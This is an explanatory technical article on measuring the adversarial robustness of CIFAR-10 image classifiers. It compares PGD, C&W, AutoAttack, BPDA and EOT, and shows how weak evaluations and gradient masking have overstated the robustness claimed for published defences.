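# Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10: modern defences compared under PGD, C&amp;W, AutoAttack, BPDA and EOT

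## What does robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measure?

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, labelled by subject, that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test photographs it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit. The limit is usually so tight that a person can hardly see the difference.

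Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10's photographs from a larger collection of 80 million tiny images. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Developers train on 50,000 images and test on the other 10,000, which include exactly 1,000 from each class. Each test image counts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. An image measures 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image. Most papers divide these numbers by 255 to put them between 0 and 1, which is where fractions such as 8/255 come from.

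### From pixel values to a wrong label

For each image, the network computes ten logits, the raw scores of the ten classes, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) turns the logits z into probabilities. The loss measures how badly the network did. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is −log p(y), where y is the correct class. If a photograph of a cat has a cat logit of 4, a dog logit of 3 and logits of 0 for the other eight classes, the probability of "cat" is 0.66 and the loss is 0.42. If a change to the pixels then lowers the cat logit to 3.4 and raises the dog logit to 3.6, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91 and the prediction becomes "dog".

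Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The attacker uses the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 3,072 pixel values increases. Changing every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss often has a large total effect, even though each change contributes little.

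Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define the result formally. Let f be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and Δ the set of changes that the attacker may make. A change δ succeeds if it belongs to Δ and

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y,

that is, if the highest logit for the altered image belongs to a wrong class. The altered image x + δ is then an adversarial image. It must also remain a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. The definition only makes sense if no change in Δ alters what the picture really shows, since a cat that an attacker has repainted as a dog would be no error of the classifier.

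### How large is 8/255?

Researchers keep Δ small by limiting the size of δ, which they measure in two main ways. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 8/255, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and each of the other 3,071 values may also change by up to 8, independently. The ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and is usually set to 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

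The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker could change a single value by 127 levels, while the ℓ∞ limit allows only 8. So 70% robust accuracy under one limit is not equivalent to 70% under the other.

The limit of 8/255 is a convention, but there are reasons not to go much higher. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 (51 levels) makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Some papers write the limit as 0.031, which is about 7.9/255 and very slightly easier to defend against.

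A real attacker has no reason to respect either limit, because rotating the photograph or covering part of it can also fool the classifier. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this and call the limits highly restrictive, but they argue that a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. A high score at 8/255 does not show that a classifier is safe in use, since it may still fail against other kinds of changes.

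### What the attacker knows

The limit on δ is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, may do and knows. On CIFAR-10 the attacker nearly always aims for any wrong label rather than a specific one. The attacker's knowledge varies more. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack they can only submit images and look at the outputs.

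Most robust accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A defence that is robust to a fully informed attacker is also robust to a less informed one. For randomised defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the distribution from which the defence draws its random numbers, but not the numbers it will draw at test time.

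### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Δ includes leaving the image unaltered, so any image that the model misclassifies without a change also counts as an error in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

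An undefended network shows why robust accuracy is needed alongside clean accuracy. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues founded, includes one such model, a WideResNet-28-10 (WRN-28-10, a residual network of depth 28 and width factor 10). In the leaderboard's copy of 2 April 2026, it has a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is 0.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds. Among the 99 entries, it ranks third by clean accuracy and last by robust accuracy. The leading entry, a much larger WRN-94-16, has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points lower, and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

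Robust accuracy alone is also misleading. A program that answers "cat" for every image is immune to all attacks and scores 10% on both clean and robust accuracy. A more realistic defence may gain robustness but make more errors on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are rare and do little harm, any such loss of accuracy may be unacceptable. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for giving no undefended models as a reference, although for CIFAR-10 it does give one, shown in the last row of the table. A single network is still a limited reference. *VanillaBench* also finds that recent robust models come closer than early ones to the clean accuracy of ordinary models, but a substantial gap remains.

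### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over every permitted change to an image, and nobody can check them all. Even if pixel values could move only in whole levels, each could take up to 17 values at a limit of 8/255, which gives about 10^3,780 variants of a single photograph. Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so there is no general shortcut either.

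An attack therefore searches. If it finds an adversarial image, the matter is settled for that photograph. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. The share of images that survive an attack is thus an upper bound:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any given attack.

Athalye and colleagues describe how this favours attackers, because a defender has to show that no method works and an attacker needs only one that does.

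*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true loss under the worst permitted changes and its measured loss under that attack. Ordinary test error is unbiased, and a larger test set makes it more precise. A weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and a larger test set does not correct this.

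A defence's robust accuracy can be much lower under a stronger attack than in its original evaluation. For PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each image before classification, Uesato and colleagues list 75% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the original style of evaluation and less than 10% under their own stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues separately reduced it to 9% at 0.031, using all 10,000 test images. It is therefore important to distinguish a defence's claimed accuracy, which its own authors published, from its best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any credible evaluation has found.

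Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of images for which a proof rules out any harmful change within the limit. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and no such narrow range is available for the strong networks at the top of the table.

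### Ten images and two attacks

Each attack can miss adversarial images, so evaluators run several and combine the results. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A succeeds on images 1 and 2, and attack B succeeds on images 3 and 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
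| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| A and B combined | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |

Attacks A and B each leave 70% of the images correctly classified, so their average is also 70%. But an attacker who has both can use A on the first two images and B on the next two, leaving only five of the ten classified correctly. Robust accuracy is therefore 50%, calculated by taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over images. Adding a third attack that never succeeds would leave this figure unchanged, but would raise the average over attacks from 70% to 77% even though the model is no less vulnerable.

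*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, evaluates one adversarially trained model at 8/255 on the whole test set. AutoAttack's four component attacks left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of the images correctly classified, an average of 47.03%. Only 29.35% stayed correctly classified under all four attacks, 184 fewer images than under the strongest single attack. The robust accuracy originally claimed for the model was 58.6%.

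Averaging has produced wrong rankings in published work. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, scored each defence by its mean result. Carlini (2019) objects in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* that this method ranked one defence first on CIFAR-10 even though earlier attacks had already shown it to be weaker than a rival under every distance measure. DEEPSEC also averaged across threat models. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would then mean that an attacker who picks a distance measure at random, and then an attack at random, fails 60% of the time, but no attacker works this way.

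*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) makes a reasonable objection to worst-case scoring, which is that the score is all or nothing for each image. A defence that eliminated nearly all adversarial changes around every image, but left a few around each, would score 0%, the same as no defence. The score therefore leaves out how many adversarial changes remain, which is what matters for accidental disturbances such as sensor noise. The objection is much weaker against a deliberate attacker, who needs to find only one remaining change. Random testing is unlikely to reveal such changes. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

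### The defences under comparison

Seven families of defence recur in the literature on CIFAR-10:

- Adversarial training creates adversarial images during training and teaches the network their correct labels.
- TRADES, a variant of it, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the predictions on an image and on its altered version.
- Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote.
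- Feature denoising places filters inside the network to clean up its intermediate results.
- Input transformation alters the image before classification, for instance by compressing or redrawing it.
- Ensembles combine the outputs of several networks.
- Adaptive test-time defences adjust the image or the network afresh for each test image. They have nothing to do with adaptive attacks, which are attacks that someone designs for one particular defence.

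RobustBench ranks only classifiers that have usable gradients, are deterministic and run no optimisation loop at test time, because Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that measures the others reliably. This excludes randomized smoothing, many input transformations and most test-time defences. Figures for those come from separate papers, which use different attacks and sometimes far fewer images. For example, Croce and Hein tested one compute-intensive randomized defence on 1,000 test images instead of 10,000.

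## How do PGD, C&amp;W and AutoAttack search, and how far apart are their results?

On an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy is roughly three to five percentage points higher under a common 20-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack with the same perturbation limit. On some other networks the difference exceeds 30 points, and in one case it is close to 90. The attacks search the same set of permitted changes, but they differ in the quantity they try to increase, the size of their steps and the number of attempts they make.

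### PGD: small steps inside a box

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the perturbation limit and then moves the image repeatedly in a direction that raises the loss. (Despite the name, it climbs.) Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update, which under an ℓ∞ limit comes to

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) ).

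Here L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each of the 3,072 gradient entries, so every value moves up or down by α. As long as the gradient stays roughly constant, this step raises the loss the most of any change of at most α per value. The projection, Proj, then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one.

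The red value of 120 from the earlier example may range from 112 to 128 at 8/255. If the random start is 125, the step size is two levels and the gradient is positive, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value goes down to 126. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the whole change δ whenever it exceeds the limit.

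PGD users must choose a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts. Croce and Hein compared step sizes on an adversarially trained WRN-34-10 that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. With 100 steps from each of five random starts, on all 10,000 test images at 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 44.93% with steps of 0.8 levels, 44.83% with steps of 2 levels and 46.46% with steps of 16 levels. A step of 16 levels spans the whole permitted range, so every value that moves lands on one of its two ends and the attack can't make fine adjustments. On this network, the choice of step size changes robust accuracy by less than two points. The differences are much larger on some of the networks discussed below, where the largest step gives the strongest attack.

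Adding steps strengthens PGD, but with diminishing returns, so a high step count is weak evidence of a strong attack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small residual network, at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 56.96% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, 49.12% under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) and 47.51% under PGD-100. Each PGD step was a tenth of the limit, so 20 steps are just enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps do not reach a better final result.

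Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and an image counts as lost if any run succeeds. They matter because the loss has many local peaks, and one run may get stuck on a low one. For Madry's network, Croce and Hein report 44.75% accuracy after one run of APGD, their improved version of PGD, and 44.56% after five, a difference of 19 images for five times the computation. On a 2019 defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which restricts the space of the network's internal features, five runs instead of one lowered accuracy from 8.16% to 4.48%.

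### C&W: the smallest successful change

PGD takes the limit as given and looks for the highest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, published in 2017, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail. In the notation of Tramèr and colleagues, it maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and λ a positive constant that sets the price of a larger change. If λ is too high, the optimiser barely touches the image and the label stays correct. If λ is too low, the attack succeeds with a change that is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search. After a success it raises λ to press for a smaller change, and after a failure it lowers λ. Each round is a complete optimisation of its own, which makes the method expensive.

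The result is a distance for each image, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. At a limit of 8/255, an image with a distance of 3/255 counts as misclassified and one with a distance of 11/255 counts as robust. A single run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every limit.

The column headed "C&W" in most CIFAR-10 tables reports something else. Its authors kept PGD, with its fixed limit, and only replaced the cross-entropy with a loss from Carlini and Wagner's paper:

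CW(x, y) = −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i.

The C&W loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Gonçalves and colleagues, for instance, describe their C&W attack as 30 steps under the ℓ∞ norm, with the same limit and step size as their PGD. It does not search for the smallest change and has no λ. The C&W column is a useful check on the loss function, but agreement between "PGD" and "C&W" is not confirmation from two different kinds of attack.

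### How a confident softmax hides the gradient

Replacing the loss can matter a great deal because of how cross-entropy behaves when a network is very sure of itself. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i,

where p_i is the probability of class i and ∇z_i the gradient of its logit. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every weight in the formula is close to zero.

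The sign step ignores the gradient's length, so a small gradient causes trouble only when the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Networks usually calculate in single precision, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The sign of zero is zero, so the step does not change the image and the network appears robust.

The photograph from the previous section, with a cat logit of 4, a dog logit of 3 and eight logits of 0, shows how easily this can happen. Multiplying all ten logits by the same positive number changes no prediction, so the network is exactly as robust as before:

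| Logits multiplied by | Cat logit | Dog logit | 1 − p(cat) | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.42 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | −10 | −0.25 |
| 200 | 800 | 600 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 | 0 | −200 | −0.25 |

In the last row cross-entropy gives the attacker nothing to follow. The gradient of the CW loss is ∇z_dog − ∇z_cat, multiplied by 200, and its sign is the same in every row. The CW loss does still grow and shrink with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Their own proposal, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the scale out:

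DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example this is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = −0.25, whatever the multiplier. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct, and it becomes positive only when the prediction is wrong.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a ResNet-18 that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, using 1,000 test images, a perturbation limit of 0.031 and 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack barely lowered accuracy. When they divided the logits by a constant and reran the attack, the measured accuracy dropped sharply. On the full test set, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%, but about 40% under PGD with the CW loss.

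Cross-entropy sometimes gives a stronger attack than the CW or DLR loss. On Madry's network, PGD with steps of two levels reduced accuracy to 44.83% with cross-entropy, 45.82% with CW and 46.30% with DLR. But across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, some for data sets other than CIFAR-10, APGD reduced accuracy to an average of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. When Croce and Hein took the best attack available for each loss on each network, CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. DLR is therefore the safer choice for an evaluator who can use only one loss, though using two is safer still.

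### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack fixes all these choices in advance, so researchers testing their own defence cannot, even by accident, pick settings that favour it. Two of its attacks use APGD (Auto-PGD), which adjusts its own step size.

APGD begins with a step size of twice the limit, or 16 levels at 8/255. It uses momentum, moving the image by 75% of the current PGD move plus 25% of the previous move, and then projects the result back inside the limit. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase of large moves is longer than the later phases. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving,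 it continues from the best image found so far.

APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The gains are usually small on well-behaved networks. On Madry's network with the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 44.81% under the best version of PGD and 44.56% under APGD.

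The complete set consists of these attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 steps, with any wrong label counting as a success.
- **APGD with targeted DLR** makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a particular wrong class t. On CIFAR-10 nine runs cover all the wrong classes. The loss is −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2), where the changed denominator keeps it from becoming constant.
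- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) also makes nine runs of 100 steps. Like the original C&W attack, it looks for the smallest successful change. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class by a flat surface and moves the image towards it. Since it uses gradients of the logits and not of the softmax probabilities, a confident softmax does not stop it.
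- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve its objective, for up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Targeting matters because an untargeted attack can use all its iterations on the highest-scoring wrong class when another would be easier to reach. For Madry's network, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 46.03% with untargeted DLR and five restarts, against 44.28% with nine target classes. AutoAttack's APGD parts alone need 1,000 forward and backward passes per image, 50 times as many as a single run of PGD-20, so its better results are partly due to more computation.

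Square Attack is useful against networks whose gradients don't help an attacker. One such defence, k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues, 2020), keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues explain that tiny changes to the image then switch different activations on and off, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the output for nearby images. On the full test set, with perturbations of up to 0.031, targeted FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. The two APGD attacks reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four together left 18.50%, compared with the claimed 52.4%. A longer run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

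### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 36 of them for CIFAR-10. They also tested some randomised models with a version that averages over repeated passes. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models, 12 of them for CIFAR-10. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant, an attack that takes much more computation. The comparison is slightly uneven because some of the original papers used only part of the test set. Using a sample of 1,000 images can easily shift a result by a point or two, but it can't account for a 30-point difference.

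The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, under each part of the attack at 8/255 on all 10,000 test images. In 2020, Pang and colleagues published a defence that replaces the usual softmax cross-entropy training loss, and they offered it both alone and combined with adversarial training. The other three methods are variants of adversarial training, described below.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | Combined | Claimed |
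|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang, new loss alone | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Pang, with adversarial training | 80.89 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 | 55.0 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
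| Bilateral training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

On Madry's network, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other, and combining them with Square Attack finds adversarial examples for only 24 more images than the best single attack. Square Attack is weaker by almost nine points, which is normal when gradients are informative. This pattern gives some confidence that the measured robust accuracy is close to the true value, although all four attacks could still miss the same adversarial images.

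Pang's network without adversarial training shows the opposite pattern. It looks almost invulnerable under APGD with cross-entropy, at 89.48% robust accuracy, but targeted DLR and FAB each reduce that to zero. Changing only the loss was enough to remove the defence's apparent robustness. PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and a step size of two levels left 85.73% with cross-entropy and 0.54% with the CW loss. Square Attack's 35.82% is also a warning sign, since an attack without gradients should not do so much better than one that uses them.

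AutoAttack made much less difference under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The five CIFAR-10 models tested at that limit scored 0.09 to 3.92 points below their claimed robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss mattered little.

### Why three variants of adversarial training lost so much

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training all change how the training images are made. Feature scattering alters images so that the network's internal features move away from those of the originals. Adversarial interpolation moves the features of one image towards those of another and mixes the labels accordingly. Bilateral training perturbs both the image and its label. The papers reported robust accuracies between 58.6% and 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced them to between 26.93% and 36.64%.

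A confident softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because the CW loss does not fix the problem. These are the results for PGD with 100 steps and five restarts on Madry's network and on adversarial interpolation, at 8/255 on the full test set:

| Loss | Madry, 2-level steps | Madry, 16-level steps | Interpolation, 2-level steps | Interpolation, 16-level steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.83 | 46.46 | 71.42 | 62.52 |
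| CW | 45.82 | 47.47 | 66.61 | 57.87 |
| DLR | 46.30 | 48.13 | 56.77 | 46.72 |

The crude 16-level steps weaken the attack on Madry's network but strengthen it by nine or ten points on adversarial interpolation, whichever loss the attack uses. Feature scattering and bilateral training show the same reversal. Croce and Hein think these defences probably shape the loss surface so that small gradient steps do not help the attack. Jumping between the ends of each pixel's range then works better because it resembles a random search partly guided by the gradient. They infer this from the step sizes without examining the loss surface directly, but the explanation fits all three methods.

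The large drop for adversarial interpolation thus has several causes. Its accuracy is 71.42% under conventional PGD. Larger steps lower this by about 9 points, and switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers it by another 16. Targeting each wrong class in turn reduces the accuracy to 37.54%, and the remaining attacks in AutoAttack reduce it to 36.45%. With only one of these improvements, the evaluation would still have overstated the robustness by a wide margin.

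All three defences provide some robustness, since an undefended network would score at or near zero. But they all score below the 44.04% of Madry's older method, which they were supposed to improve on. Adversarial interpolation's claimed 68.7% would have made it the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study at 8/255. The model that came first, by Carmon and colleagues, had a claimed accuracy of 62.5% and a measured accuracy of 59.53%.

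### How large the gap is in a 2026 paper

Authors still publish PGD and C&W results beside AutoAttack, so the attacks can be compared on current work. Gonçalves and colleagues evaluated the following networks on CIFAR-10's test set at 8/255. Under "Worst of these", an image is lost if the network misclassifies it without an attack or if FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 or C&W succeeds. A3 is their proposed module, which rescales activations inside the network.

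| Network and training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | Worst of these | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 85.04 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 46.05 | 44.28 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.02 | 51.59 | 50.48 | 48.93 | 48.26 | 46.98 |
| WRN-34-10, adversarial training | 87.57 | 51.58 | 49.83 | 51.60 | 49.27 | 48.18 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 86.39 | 52.69 | 50.86 | 52.12 | 50.25 | 49.33 |
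| ResNet-18, adversarial training with A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 57.01 | 52.33 | 51.04 | 47.28 |

For the four networks without A3, robust accuracy is 3.4 to 4.8 points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack, and 2.0 to 3.9 points higher under C&W than under AutoAttack. Taking the worst case over the simpler attacks closes more than half of the PGD-20 gap, leaving one to two points. This takes little extra computation for anyone who has already run those attacks.

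PGD can come closer to AutoAttack's result when it runs for more steps on a better loss. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, lists results for 40 steps of PGD on the margin between logits, the same quantity as in the CW loss, on the full test set at 8/255. A WRN-70-16 trained with TRADES kept 57.90% accuracy under this attack and 57.05% under AutoAttack; Zhong takes these figures from an earlier paper by Gowal and colleagues. The same architecture trained with Zhong's own loss kept 59.35% and 57.77%. The gap between the two attacks is therefore 0.85 points for TRADES and 1.58 for the new loss, which reduces the new loss's lead over TRADES from 1.45 points under PGD to 0.72 under AutoAttack.

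Adding A3 to the adversarially trained ResNet-18 improves its accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20, 4.1 under C&W and 3.0 under AutoAttack. The gain under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD-20, is only about a third as large as the PGD-20 gain. With A3, accuracy is also more than 11 points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. This suggests that cross-entropy gradients are less informative on this network than on the plain ones, which is a reason to test it further with attacks designed for it.

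A defence that slightly raises accuracy under PGD-20 can lower it under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested CAS, a 2021 module that suppresses some of the network's channels, on the same ResNet-18. It raised PGD-20 accuracy from 49.12% to 50.02% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 43.40%. CIFS, a similar module from the same year, raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6. A gain of one or two points under PGD-20 alone is therefore no evidence that a defence has made the network more robust.

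## How do BPDA and EOT test defences whose gradients mislead?

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't lead to adversarial images that exist, so attacks that follow those gradients overstate the model's robustness. One case is a softmax so confident that it leaves PGD almost no gradient to follow. Changing the loss fixes that case, but it doesn't help when a defence puts a rounding step or a random draw between the image and the logits. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces a useless gradient with the gradient of a similar, smooth function. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws of a defence's randomness. Both run inside PGD or a similar attack and change only the gradient it follows.

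Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network acquires in training. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Numerical instability has the same effect.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one pass to the next because the defence draws random numbers, for instance to resize the image or switch off neurons. A single gradient describes only the draw that produced it.
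- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence passes the image through a network many times before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, and fifty factors of 0.5 make about 10⁻¹⁵, while fifty factors of 2 make about 10¹⁵.

### BPDA: exact forwards, approximate backwards

Suppose a defence applies a preprocessor g to the image and then a classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

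∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x),

where J_g(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g. The second factor is the ordinary gradient of an ordinary network, so the trouble lies in J_g. If g rounds pixel values, J_g is zero almost everywhere.

Most preprocessors return nearly the same image, g(x) ≈ x, because the classifier would otherwise lose accuracy. The derivative of a function that returns its input unchanged is the identity matrix, so the attacker can simply leave J_g out:

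∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

With BPDA, the attacker picks a smooth approximation for any layer without a useful derivative, runs the real layer on the forward pass and uses the approximation's derivative on the backward pass. For a preprocessor, the approximation can be the identity function. The attacker then runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the gradient at its output and applies that gradient to the original image.

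This example uses one red pixel value and a defence that rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16, so 117 becomes 112. The attacker may change the original value by up to 8 levels, to anything from 109 to 125, and values above 120 become 128. In this example, the classifier's loss is 0.40 at 112, rises by 0.05 per level up to 118 and then falls by 0.01 per level, which makes it 0.60 at 128. The table shows the red value, its rounded version and the resulting loss as PGD moves in steps of two levels.

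| | True gradient | Identity in both directions | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 117 → 112, 0.40 | 117 → 112, 0.40 | 117 → 112, 0.40 |
| After step 1 | 117 → 112, 0.40 | 119 → 112, 0.40 | 119 → 112, 0.40 |
| After step 2 | 117 → 112, 0.40 | 117 → 112, 0.40 | 121 → 128, 0.60 |

A pixel value of 117 still rounds to 112 after a slight change, so the true gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never changes the pixel. BPDA instead uses the slope of the loss at 112, which is positive, and raises the pixel value until it rounds to 128.

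An attacker who replaces the rounding in both directions is attacking a classifier without the defence. That classifier's loss has begun to fall at 119, so the attack reverses direction and then moves between 117 and 119, both of which the real defence rounds to 112. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the function in both directions failed completely against PixelDefend. Against thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel value as a string of zeros and ones, it was many times less effective than BPDA.

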